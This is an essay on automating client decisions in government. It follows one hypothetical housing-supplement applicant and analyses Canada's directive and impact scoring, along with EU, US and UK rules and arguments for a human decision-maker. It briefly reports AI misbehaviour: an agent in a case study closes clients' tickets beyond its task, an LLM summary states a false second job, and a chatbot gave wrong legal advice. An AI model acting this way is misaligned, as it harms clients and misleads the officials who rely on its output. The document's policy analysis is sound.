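# Automating assessments and decisions about clients in public administration: caution or prohibition

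## Clients, administrative decisions and degrees of automation

Automated decision-making in public administration is the use of computer systems to do some or all of the work of an official decision about a person or business. The decision may concern a benefit, a visa, a place in care or a debt. Governments disagree about how much automation to allow. Some publish guidance that permits it with extra care, some legislate against parts of it, and some have started to loosen earlier limits. Much of the disagreement depends on what the software does in a case, which is often unclear when people say that "the computer decided".

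A *client* is a person or business that a public body serves or decides about, including foreigners abroad and the government's own employees. An *administrative decision* is an official decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This definition follows the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which most federal departments in Canada have had to obey since April 2020. The Secretariat sets administrative policy for those departments. Administrative decisions include granting a permit or a benefit, admitting someone to the country, appointing someone to a public service job and approving a drug for sale. Opening an investigation into a person's conduct is also an administrative decision, although the person has not yet lost anything at that point.

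An *automated decision system* is any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of the official who decides. This definition is very wide because it includes technology that only assists the official.

*Discretion* is an official's legal room to choose between outcomes based on the circumstances of the case. *Automated Decision Making* (2025), by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia's federal complaints body, lists statutory wording that creates discretion, such as "the Secretary may", a "fit and proper person" and the "public interest". The facts alone do not settle such a decision, because the official must also choose how much weight to give each one. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for Australian agencies that want new legislation, gives the example of deciding whether a person has made reasonable efforts.

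### One application, from intake to appeal

Suppose a Canadian federal department pays a monthly housing supplement. The law requires applicants to be at least 18, to earn less than $2,400 a month and to have made reasonable efforts to find a cheaper home. It also lets the minister waive the income limit in cases of hardship. Marta Novak, a cleaner, earns $2,150 a month and has spent the spring looking at cheaper flats. She applies for the supplement and is entitled to it.

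**Intake.** Marta uploads a form, photographs of her payslips and an identity document. Software checks that she has filled in every mandatory field, turns the payslips into database entries and compares the identity document with its expected format. Canadian departments already have such tools. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the federal government's public register of AI systems, describes one that converts scanned permit documents into structured data and another that verifies identity documents by computer vision. Few people would call any of this deciding, but if the software misread a digit on a payslip, every later step would use the wrong income for Marta.

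**Data matching.** The department compares Marta's declaration with tax and employment records. Names and addresses rarely match exactly across databases, so the software uses fuzzy matching, which accepts close matches. Here it wrongly adds to her file the $600 monthly wage of another Marta Novak, who lives two streets away, and the income on her file rises to $2,750.

In **triage**, software sorts applications into queues. The gap between Marta's declared and matched income raises her *risk score*, an estimate of how likely a case is to involve error, fraud or harm, and her file is placed among the suspicious ones. Triage can matter just as much for the files it does not flag. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a commentary on the British legislation by the law firm Burges Salmon, points out that many large systems, such as credit scoring, send only the exceptions to a person. If Marta's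 department worked that way, nobody would read the ordinary files, and the sorting would in effect decide them.

**Summary.** A language model, software that generates text from patterns in a very large body of writing, condenses forty pages into one. The summary lists an undeclared second job as a fact and omits Marta's covering note, in which she says she has one employer.

Assessing a client may involve arithmetic, such as comparing her income with a limit, or judgment, such as deciding whether she made reasonable efforts to find housing. Software can also produce a number for such efforts, for instance by counting her letters to landlords.

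**Recommendation.** The screen shows "refuse: income above limit". Nothing on it reminds the officer of the hardship waiver.

**Decision.** Instead of letting the system issue the refusal, the department has put a *human in the loop*, so a person must act before a decision takes effect. The officer has a long queue, reads the summary and clicks to confirm. She could have made an *override*, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Researchers disagree about how prone experts are to it, and *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) cites studies on both sides. Whether the officer's click counts as human involvement is also a legal question. British data protection law treats a decision as solely automated when no person was meaningfully involved,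 as the law firm Wiggin explains in *Automated decision making*.

Marta has now suffered a *wrongful refusal*, a decision that denies a client something they are entitled to. The opposite error is a *wrongful award*, which grants a client something they are not entitled to. The same matching software would cause a wrongful award if it failed to detect a second job that an applicant really had.

To give clients notice of a decision, software fills in a letter and sends it. The 2023 edition of the Canadian directive obliged departments to tell clients that a system takes part in the decision, to explain afterwards how and why they reached it, and to set out any ways of challenging it, in a form that varied with the stakes. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to make systems more transparent, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The quality of the explanation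 matters a lot. A letter that reads "your income exceeds the limit" matches the file but is nearly useless to Marta, while one that names the second employer lets her see the mistake at once.

**Appeal.** Marta asks the department to reconsider its decision. If the department had fully automated that decision, this would be *review on request*, in which a person examines an automated decision only after the client asks. This moves work onto the client, who has to open the letter, understand it and object in time. It also catches errors unevenly, since a client who wrongly received an award has little reason to complain. Software can help at this stage too, by routing appeals or assembling the file. But a reviewer who receives the same one-page summary will probably repeat the officer's mistake.

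*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) sets out Parasuraman's model from research on human-machine interaction, which separates four kinds of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A ten-level scale describes how much the machine does, from nothing to everything, and the level can differ between steps of a single process. In Marta's case, the error arose during the matching, which ran unsupervised. The department's only human safeguard was the click required for the refusal.

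### What the Canadian rules cover

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* distinguishes full from partial automation. Under *full automation*, the system makes the decision about the client on its own. Under *partial automation*, the system contributes by giving an officer information, making an assessment that influences the officer, or making one of several decisions that lead to the final one. Showing the officer a score or a summary is enough to make a decision partially automated. Marta's refusal therefore counts as partially automated in several ways, even though an officer made the final decision.

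The Secretariat drew the boundary this widely because departments were unsure which systems an earlier version of the directive covered. That version referred to systems that "recommend or make" a decision. In the Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation*, officials conceded that the line between recommending and making a decision was unclear and said they had always meant to include any system that influences the process.

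The directive applies to systems that replace or assist human judgement, discretion or critical thought, but not to those that only perform a calculation or apply a plain criterion from a law or regulation. The Secretariat's examples show that it can cover one task and exclude a similar one.

| Outside the directive | Inside the directive |
|---|---|
| Limiting a programme to people aged 18 or over, where the regulation clearly says so | Examining a financial transaction to estimate the probability of fraud |
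| Checking that a form has no empty mandatory fields | Matching data from several sources and presenting the result to an officer |
| Sorting applications by age or province, under rules in legislation | Sorting applications by complexity, under criteria that a machine has defined |
| Summarising an unclassified news article for staff | Summarising a client's information for the officer who determines eligibility |
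| A chatbot that directs clients to government websites | A chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action |

Whether a system falls within scope has very little to do with its technical sophistication. A one-line rule that refers anyone with three addresses in two years to the fraud team would be in scope, because somebody devised it from experience, while a language model that summarises the news would not.

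The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, whose founding statute exempts it. It does not bind national security systems, though the Secretariat encourages departments to comply as far as they can. Systems that predate April 2020 are exempt until the department significantly changes them. Laboratory experiments are also exempt, but pilots that contribute to decisions about even a few real clients are not.

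Australian officials describe partial automation in much the same terms, but they apply the strictest legal requirement to the deciding step. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells agencies that a system that itself makes a decision under legislation needs express authority in that legislation, and that the provision must nominate someone, usually a minister or the agency head, who bears ultimate responsibility. The law then typically treats the system's decision as that person's own, even though they may never have seen the file.

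### Rules, scores, text and actions

The word "AI" covers systems that fail in different ways. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined 91 influential papers on AI in government and judged that 41% drew conclusions broader than the system under study could support. They propose five categories, but four are enough here if we combine the two kinds of system that learn a specific task from data.

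*Coded rules* are instructions that programmers write out in full. Several American states use them to run benefits, in systems such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS. Typically, errors arise when a programmer mistranslates the law and the computer applies the mistake to everyone. A correctly coded rule can also do harm. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of code that declines anyone unemployed for more than six months, which may exclude women on maternity leave. If a regulation contained that rule in plain words, the software applying it would probably fall outside the Canadian directive. The directive's exemption for clear legal criteria makes good sense for a single age limit, but less for thousands of interlocking provisions.

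Coding a rule also changes who has discretion. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) traces this argument to Michael Lipsky, who wrote in 1980 that frontline officials make the real policy through the attention and leniency they give each person, and to Bovens and Zouridis, who argued in 2002 that computerisation transfers this power to system designers. An official at a counter could soften a rule for Marta, whereas a designer decides months earlier how it will apply to everyone, without having met her.

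*Statistical scores* come from formulas that a computer fits to past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, rates families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a model fitted to old child welfare records. Experts can read the weights in that model, but not in more complex models such as deep neural networks, which they have to test by observing how they behave. A score that is accurate on average can still be wrong about an individual client. The typical error is to apply an old pattern to a new person. If investigators used to visit poor districts more often, the records will contain more findings from those districts, and people who live there will get higher scores.

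*Generative models* produce text, and their errors are typically false statements that read fluently. New York City launched the MyCity chatbot to guide business owners through local regulation, but it gave the wrong answer that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Asking the model for an explanation does not solve the problem, because the explanation may not reflect how the model produced the answer.

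*Agents* are usually generative models with access to other software, so that they can search records, submit forms and send messages over a series of steps. Governments have little experience with them. Estonia is upgrading its Bürokratt chatbot so that it can query state databases by itself, and hopes eventually to have it coordinate the agents of different agencies. The error to expect from an agent is that it acts on an early mistake. An agent that accepted the false match in Marta's file might stop another of her benefits and write to the tax office before any officer opened the case. Because checking the finished decision would be too late to prevent this, Rystrøm and colleagues want officials to be able to monitor and interrupt an agent while it runs. They also warn that no current evaluation accurately measures how well agents do administrative work.

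### Three positions

The first position is to permit automation with caution. Canada does this by assigning each system one of four impact levels, from little impact to very high, which determine the safeguards it needs, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The second is to prohibit automation of some decisions by legally requiring a human decision-maker, whatever safeguards the software has. The third is to automate the decision and have a person correct it when the client asks. Britain has moved in this direction with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows automated decisions in more circumstances than before, according to the law firm FSP's *UK data protection reform and maintaining adequacy*.

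## The case for caution: safeguards that rise with the stakes

Government staff use most of their software for tasks that involve no decisions about people, such as translating web pages, booking rooms and tidying up memos. A mistake in these tasks might waste an afternoon. Guidance is much stricter when software is used in decisions about clients, for reasons that mostly have little to do with the technology.

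A client can lose a lot from a wrong decision. Marta's housing supplement pays part of her rent, and a refusal that the department reverses after six months still leaves her with six months of arrears. She also can't apply elsewhere, because nobody else pays the supplement. A customer whom one bank wrongly turns down can try another, and the first bank loses the business, whereas the department loses nothing by refusing Marta.

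The law also requires more of a public body, which has to follow a fair procedure and give reasons. In the directive's definitions, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat notes that the degree of fairness the law requires increases or decreases with the significance of the decision and its impact on people's rights and interests. Requiring stronger safeguards when the stakes are higher applies the same principle to software.

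The remaining reason does come from the technology, which can repeat one mistake in every case. Suppose 200 officers each handle 300 supplement applications a year. An officer who misunderstands the hardship waiver can harm at most 300 people, and a colleague may notice that her refusals look odd. A programmer who misunderstands it affects all 60,000 applications, and there are no normal-looking files to compare them with. Once somebody finds the fault, however, one correction fixes every later case. The argument therefore supports testing before launch and monitoring afterwards at least as strongly as it supports assigning an officer to every file.

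### Canada's advice on generative AI

In February 2024 the Canadian government encouraged departments to explore generative AI but advised restraint where clients were concerned. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the use of generative AI* (2024) said that generative AI "may not be suited for use in administrative decision-making at this stage". This was advice, not a ban, so a department could still have a language model summarise a client's data or determine eligibility if it complied with the directive.

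The officials' main reason was that the design of generative models limits a department's ability to ensure transparency, accountability and fairness, even when the model only informs an officer's decision. They also pointed to suppliers' terms of use. At the time, OpenAI told users not to use ChatGPT in decisions about public assistance, migration or asylum, among other things, and Google prohibited automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being. This second reason is weaker, because a supplier can change its terms and a department can run its own model, but neither change would resolve the concern about transparency.

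According to the guide, officials consider that a generated summary of an application could be new personal information about the client. Canada's Privacy Act requires departments to take all reasonable steps to keep the personal information used in a decision accurate, up to date and complete, and the client can ask to see and correct it. On this reading, somebody should have checked the undeclared second job in Marta's summary before an officer relied on it, and Marta could have it corrected if she found out that the summary existed.

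Officials have since become more comfortable with models that work on client files. In its June 2025 guide to the directive's scope, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat treats producing a summary for an eligibility officer as an ordinary use that the directive governs. The Government of Canada's more recent *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* lists checking applications against eligibility rules, summarising files and recommending outcomes among the technology's opportunities. In that guide, officials still want people to make the final decisions.

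### From questionnaire to impact level

The directive makes the general advice mandatory. A department must first complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system it plans, at the start of the design phase. It must complete the assessment again before launch, to confirm that the answers describe what its staff built, and publish the final results. The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat.

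The risk questions cover six areas, and the points from them add up to the *raw impact score*, which can reach 169. The mitigation questions, worth up to 77 points, cover whom the department consulted and what it has done about data quality, fair procedure and privacy. Only a department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its raw impact score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the impact level: up to 25% is level I, 26% to 50% is level II, 51% to 75% is level III and anything higher is level IV.

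Level I decisions have little or no impact, and any effects are brief and reversible. At level III the effects are ongoing and hard to reverse, and at level IV they are irreversible and perpetual. The duties below come from the 2023 edition of the directive.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may decide | The system alone | The system alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
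| Review by qualified experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Explanation | Published for common results | Given to the client with any refusal | Given to the client with any refusal | Given to the client with any refusal |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
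| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the department's most senior civil servant, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. From level II up, departments must also analyse how the system affects different groups of people.

The most important change comes at level III. From that level up, the department must build specific points of human intervention into the process, and a person must make the final decision. At lower levels, a system may refuse a client without anyone looking at the file.

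The June 2025 amendment appears to have kept this boundary. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft that officials prepared in November 2024, includes it. The adopted text differs from the draft at least in its numbering, judging by the clauses the Secretariat now cites. But the Government of Canada lists transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring among the amendment's main improvements and mentions no relaxation of the human role. The Secretariat's current page on the questionnaire also still describes human involvement as increasing with the level.

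Much of the draft tightened the rules. At levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and could override the system. At levels III and IV, they would review its output for accuracy and appropriateness. Every level would require notice to clients and the approval of a senior official. A client who received a refusal at level II or above would learn how officers had used the system's output, which is what Marta needed. Departments would also have to record complaints and overrides and act on what they found. If officers overrode a system in 2 of 10,000 cases, the department would at least have reason to ask whether the system was very good or the officers were too tired to check its output properly.

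The draft also dropped the 2023 edition's separate section on the consequences of non-compliance and its duty to release custom source code, which had exceptions for secret and otherwise exempt material.

Departments had a year to bring systems that predated the amendment into compliance. *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, from a digital services firm's *The Button Newsletter*, gave the deadline as 24 June 2026.

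### A worked example

Suppose Marta's department wants software to match her data, summarise her file, recommend an outcome and, if the rules allow, issue refusals by itself. The maximum score for each area below is real, but the department's scores are invented.

| Risk area | Maximum | Department's score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 |
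| Impact | 52 | 26 |
| Data | 55 | 33 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 93 |

A score of 93 out of 169 is 55%, which falls in level III. Whether it stays there depends on the mitigation questions, where a department needs at least 62 of the 77 points to reach the 80% threshold for the deduction.

If the department has 61 mitigation points, its score remains 93 and an officer must make the final decision on every application. If it has 62, it deducts 15% and its score falls to about 79 points, or 47%, which puts the system at level II, where it may refuse Marta on its own. The extra point could come from another round of consultation, with no change to Marta, her rent or the matching software.

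This can happen to any system with a raw score between roughly 87 and 99. A scoring scheme with levels has to put its cut-offs somewhere, and it makes sense to reward departments that reduce their risks. But it is odd to reward them by letting them drop one safeguard, the officer's decision, in exchange for others that may do nothing about the error at hand. Consulting the public, for example, would not have revealed that there were two Marta Novaks.

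The weights are also open to question. The data area carries more points than the impact area, which covers the client's rights, health and income. A system with the highest possible scores for both impact and decision would have 60 points, or 36%, and would need about 27 more from the other areas before the directive required a person to decide. Most systems with grave effects probably get those points, since they tend to use sensitive data about vulnerable people, but a very simple rule with very harsh effects might not.

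The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for measures it cannot confirm, but on the risk questions a team that knows little about its own system will report less risk.

Real assessments show how much depends on the level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps manage the employment insurance workload records a raw score of 30, under an older version of the scoring, and level I. The department therefore did not have to notify clients or get an expert review. As reassurance, the same document states that officers recalculate a file if the client inquires about it. This protects clients who ask, but those who have never heard of the model have less reason to ask.

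### Agents, confirmations and tired reviewers

The questionnaire suits a system that produces an output and stops, but agents also take actions, with varying degrees of independence. The Government of Canada's agentic AI guide illustrates this range with the example of scheduling a meeting. At the lowest level, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second, it drafts an invitation for approval. At the third, it schedules the meeting itself on a general instruction. At the highest, it monitors people's calendars and reschedules within set limits.

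For many government purposes, officials recommend staying near the bottom of that range: narrow internal tasks, limited permissions, and accountable public servants who make the final decisions and authorise any consequential action. An agent should start with permission only to read and draft. Its designers should add a confirmation step wherever it would send, publish, approve, spend or update a record. They may omit this step only if the expected impact is demonstrably low and staff can trivially reverse the action. Stopping one of Marta's other benefits would require confirmation because of its impact, even if staff could trivially reverse it.

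The guide emphasises reversibility. Staff should be able to preview an agent's actions, pause it and restore an earlier state. There should also be a log that the agent cannot alter and an off switch outside its control. If staff could not fully undo an action, lawyers should consider whether an agent is appropriate at all.

One of the guide's case studies describes an agent that drafts replies to clients. During a surge in demand, it starts closing their tickets because certain reply actions in the ticketing software automatically mark a case as resolved. In the recommended design, the agent can only draft replies and pauses itself if it triggers a closure, and staff have a tested way to reopen tickets. This would work well for the department, but the client may still have waited a fortnight for an answer that nobody was preparing. Reopening the ticket does not recover that time, and the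 effects of an action on a client can be much harder to reverse than the change in the database.

The officials acknowledge that confirmation steps also take time. They ask for a plan that sets out how much oversight an agent needs, who will pay for it and how the department will deal with "human-in-the-loop fatigue". If an agent takes 12 actions that need confirmation on each of 60,000 applications a year, officers face 720,000 confirmations. At 30 seconds each, these take 6,000 hours, or the full-time work of about four people, but a department that budgets for only four leaves them no time to read the files. At five minutes each, which might be enough to open the file, the confirmations take 60,000 hours, or the full-time work of nearly 40 people.

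The guide also describes *automation drift*, in which staff under pressure may begin to treat a ranking or summary as the decision, and their skills may fade from lack of use. Officials suggest that experts occasionally do the agent's task by hand and compare results, which could reveal a decline in the experts' or the agent's performance. Experiments have tested whether reviewers catch errors in practice.

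### Automating approvals and leaving refusals to officers

A department can save officers' time without letting software refuse anybody, by having the system approve the easy cases and send everything else to a person. Approvals and refusals are treated differently because a wrongful refusal harms the client immediately, while a wrongful approval at first harms mainly the state.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, works this way. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine automated decision models, all of which can only approve. Most approve less than their names suggest. A visitor visa requires both *eligibility*, meaning that the applicant meets the programme's requirements, and *admissibility*, meaning that nothing such as a criminal record bars them from Canada. The visitor visa model approves the eligibility of routine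 applications, and an officer then assesses admissibility and makes the final decision.

Only two of the nine models can grant a final approval without an officer. One handles electronic travel authorisations, the light check for visitors who do not need a visa. The other handled a temporary emergency measure for Ukrainians. Four of the models use advanced analytics alongside officer-written rules, and the rest use only officer-written rules. The approach is still spreading. The Open Government Portal lists a November 2025 assessment for a model that streamlines eligibility checks on study permit extensions.

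Approvals-only automation has an advantage over a human in the loop. It never recommends refusal, so it does not depend on an officer's willingness to disagree with such a recommendation. But if officers know that the software has already approved the routine files, they may regard the ones that reach them as suspect. IRCC anticipated a similar problem with triage. In an assessment of a set of rule-based tools, IRCC (2023) reported that it trains officers not to let the sorting influence them, and that the manual describes the groups as administrative and no guide to a client's risk.

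IRCC also monitors whether officers reach the same positive eligibility decisions as its tools. This is a sensible test for wrongful approvals, but it cannot show whether officers treat the remaining files more harshly than they would without the tool. To find out, the department could mix some routine files into officers' queues without telling them which ones the software would have approved, and compare refusal rates over time.

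Unequal waiting times are a subtler concern. Clients who resemble past successful applicants get a quick answer, while unusual ones wait for an officer. IRCC's *Using technology responsibly* states that the department builds its tools with information from past applications, checks them for bias before launch and monitors them afterwards. If officers once approved applicants from some countries more readily than equally qualified applicants from others, a model fitted to their decisions could make the less favoured group wait longer. That would be unequal treatment even though nobody would be refused automatically.

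The design also suits some programmes better than others. In a benefit system, a client may have to repay a wrongful award years later. The design would have done little for Marta. Her file showed an income of $2,750, so she would have missed the automatic approval and gone to an officer, who would have seen the same wrong income and might not have known about the other Marta Novak.

### What other governments require

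Other governments also make safeguards depend on the stakes, but they disagree about what triggers them. Canada's directive covers even a summary on an officer's screen. The American threshold is higher. Under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material or similarly significant effects on people. Agencies must then test it in advance, assess its impact, monitor it, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements for a particular system. A score that is one of several things an officer considers might fall outside the American requirements, but Canada's directive would still cover it.

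Softer guidance elsewhere leaves more to the agency's judgment. Britain's *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) asks officials to keep meaningful human control at the right stages and lets them decide which stages those are. New Zealand's *Algorithm Charter* (2020) has signatories rate an algorithm by the likelihood and severity of unintended harm. Australia is the exception because it requires express authority in legislation, which gives parliament a say that a questionnaire does not.

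The European Union goes furthest in attaching legal duties to a risk category. Its AI Act treats a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. Providers of these systems must manage risks, govern their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and ensure accuracy and human oversight, according to a commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. A public authority must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

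A provider can avoid the high-risk category if its system poses no significant risk of harm and does only limited work, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory task. According to the draft guidelines in datenrecht.ch's *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*, a system has no material influence on a decision if it does not affect its substance and therefore its outcome. The exemption might cover software that turned Marta's payslips into database entries, but it would not cover software that recommended refusing her. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's view that a provider cannot make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

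This seems right insofar as a busy officer may change very little. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, agrees that the design of oversight matters. In a checklist on human intervention, EDPS (2026) recommends formal and fail-safe oversight for high-risk processing and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere.

None of the high-risk duties bind benefits agencies yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new date for benefit systems as 2 December 2027. Until then, Europeans have to rely mainly on data protection law, including the limits on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation.

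### Who checks the department's answers?

Caution of this kind works only if someone applies it honestly, and in Canada the department that wants the system also fills in the questionnaire. The department has an incentive to prefer level II to level III, which requires an officer's involvement in every decision and the deputy head's signature. It also decides whether the directive applies at all, and that earlier judgment may matter more because it attracts less attention.

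Some entries on IRCC's own list are doubtful. The department marks four triage tools, including the one for study permits, as needing no assessment, on the grounds that they do not make or recommend an administrative decision. All four sort applications by rules that officers developed. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's scope guide, triage is exempt only when the rules come from legislation. IRCC could fairly answer that its tools only determine which officer gets a file and do not assess anything about the client. The list may also predate the scope guide. Still, it is hard to tell from the two documents why the study permit tool is exempt.

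Another entry describes a tool that consolidates application information into a spreadsheet for officers. Its assessment is "in progress", although the directive requires departments to publish one before a system goes live. This may not be a breach, since the tool could be old enough to be exempt. The travel authorisation system is one of only two on the list that can make a final decision without an officer. It has no assessment, and IRCC never had to do one, because the system predates the directive.

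When critics object that departments grade themselves, the usual reply is that the departments publish the results. The criticisms in the last two paragraphs were possible because IRCC published its list. Outsiders can also compare the published assessments with the federal register of AI systems, and *Bureaucratic Silences* shows that researchers are already reading the register critically. From level II upwards, qualified experts must also review the system, although the department chooses them and may hire a contractor.

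The central rules have tightened as well. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended requiring publication before launch, and the 2023 edition did so. The Secretariat consulted again for its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The draft that followed would require each department, before launch, to send the Secretariat a summary of how its system is fair and effective. The Secretariat's current page cites a second reporting clause that the 2023 edition lacked, so some version of this requirement probably took effect. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the team in charge of the questionnaire calls it a work in progress and has changed its criteria and scoring over the years.

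These are real improvements, but they mostly produce more documents. A reader of a published assessment can see that a department claimed 62 mitigation points but cannot easily tell whether the correct score was 61. Checking the score would take someone with access to the system and the authority to delay it. The Treasury Board has that authority at level IV, but at level II, where the system may refuse clients by itself, the draft gives it to the official responsible for the programme.

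The exemptions are harder to defend on grounds of risk. The Canada Revenue Agency, which falls outside the directive, collects income tax and pays the child benefit, so it decides about more households than almost any department. The Canadian Armed Forces also fall outside it because they do not meet the legal definition of a department. According to AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)* (2023), the 2023 edition also exempted Parliament's watchdogs, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. A covered department can ask the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board for an exception to a particular requirement.

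There are good reasons for some of these gaps. The watchdogs need to be independent of the ministers they scrutinise, and a cabinet committee that approved the Auditor General's software would compromise that independence. The exempt bodies also remain subject to other law, and any of them could adopt the directive voluntarily. But Marta faces the same risk from a bad match whether the housing department or the tax agency runs the software. If the safeguards are supposed to rise with the stakes for the client, the case for covering the tax agency is among the strongest.

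## The case for a human decision-maker

Canada's rules treat a human officer as one safeguard among several, and a department with enough mitigation points can decide without one. Some people would reject this substitution on principle because they think the state owes certain clients a decision by a person, much as it owes a defendant a trial, and that no amount of testing or consultation can replace it.

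Some arguments for a human decision-maker, such as those about accuracy, work only if officers get more cases right than the software does. Evidence about error rates could therefore refute them, but it would leave arguments about dignity largely unaffected, because those don't depend on officers making fewer errors.

The fullest case against all of these arguments is *A Right to a Human Decision*, by the American law professor Huq (2020). He considers accuracy, the client's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and the wider effects on society, and finds that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. He defines a human decision as one in which a person looks at the case after the software has classified the client. People are involved in designing every system, so a right to human involvement at any stage would be too easy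 to satisfy.

### Arguments that need accurate officers

The simplest argument is that software makes mistakes and a person can catch them. A person may also notice that a sensible general assumption fails in a particular case. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness can adjust the estimate. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) makes a similar argument for empathy, using the example of a teacher who asks why a student is failing, learns that he looks after his siblings, and extends his deadlines.

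Huq objects that reviewers also create errors. Suppose the housing department's system decides 10,000 applications and gets 95% of them right, which leaves 500 errors. Officers review every decision and catch 40% of the errors, or 200. But they also overturn 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, or 285, so the department ends up with 585 errors. At that catch rate, the review reduces errors only if officers overturn fewer than about 2% of the correct decisions. I have invented these figures, but Huq cites studies of probation officers whose overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate. He also mentions Flint, Michigan, where pressure from residents led the city in 2018 to give up a very effective tool for locating defective water pipes and return to human choices, which had a far lower hit rate.

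Simply counting errors treats them all as equal, though. If officers review only refusals, the errors they add are wrongful awards, which leave nobody in arrears. Huq replies that an undeserved award uses up a benefit that a needier person could have had. This is right for a shelter with forty beds but less convincing for Marta's supplement, which the department pays to everyone who qualifies. An extra award there costs taxpayers money but does not displace the next applicant.

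A better version of the argument is that an official can respond to facts that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. This gives Lipsky's frontline officials an advantage over Bovens and Zouridis's system designers, who can provide only for the situations they think of. Suppose Marta exceeded the income limit for one month because her employer paid three months of late wages at once. Nobody had listed late wages as a form of hardship, but an officer could see what had happened and use the waiver. This assumes that the law lets the officer act on the new fact, and that the officer finds it and weighs it sensibly.

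Huq questions the first assumption. Many benefit rules list every relevant fact, so a new fact outside the list makes no difference, whoever decides. That is true of the income limit but not of the hardship waiver, so an officer's discretion depends on how the legislature wrote the rule. Huq also thinks that if software keeps missing something relevant, the department should improve its data, because correcting cases one at a time may let it keep a bad system for longer. But a department can do both, and one that never reads its files may not find out about late wages at all. Huq accepts that individual reviews can help diagnose a wider fault.

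The argument from unforeseen facts has also become somewhat weaker since 2020. Huq was writing about tools that learn from a fixed set of variables. A language model can read a covering letter and may respond to a fact that nobody listed, but it may also leave the letter out, as in Marta's file.

In practice, Huq's position is closer to his opponents' than it first appears. He would not use machines for decisions that have an ethical component, or for those where the state has no sound measure of what it wants to predict. Whether Marta's situation amounts to hardship is arguably an ethical question, so he could leave the waiver to an officer and still oppose a general right to a human decision-maker.

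Another difficulty is that officers have to ration their discretion. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who follows a standard rule but can override it only a limited number of times over a series of cases. Her best strategy is to use an override only when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping it for later. With two cases and one override left, that value is the average gain from overriding the rule in the last case. If half of all cases offer no gain and the rest offer 10 points on average, that value is 5 points. She should therefore let the standard decision stand in a case where an override would gain 4 points, even though she knows the decision is wrong.

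How often a decision-maker should override the standard rule depends on how the gains from overriding are distributed across cases, not on their overall size. If a few cases offer enormous gains, she should save her overrides for them. If the gains are all fairly similar, she should use her overrides early. In records from homelessness services in St. Louis, Pokharel and colleagues found that overrides towards a type of housing became more common when places in it came free, and that override rates peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. They had to infer the standard rule from the data, and they warn that staffing and intake schedules could explain the calendar pattern. Still, if a client's chance of an exception depends on the day of the week, the decision does not rest entirely on the client's circumstances, as the case for a human decision-maker assumes.

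### Arguments that hold even if officers are less accurate

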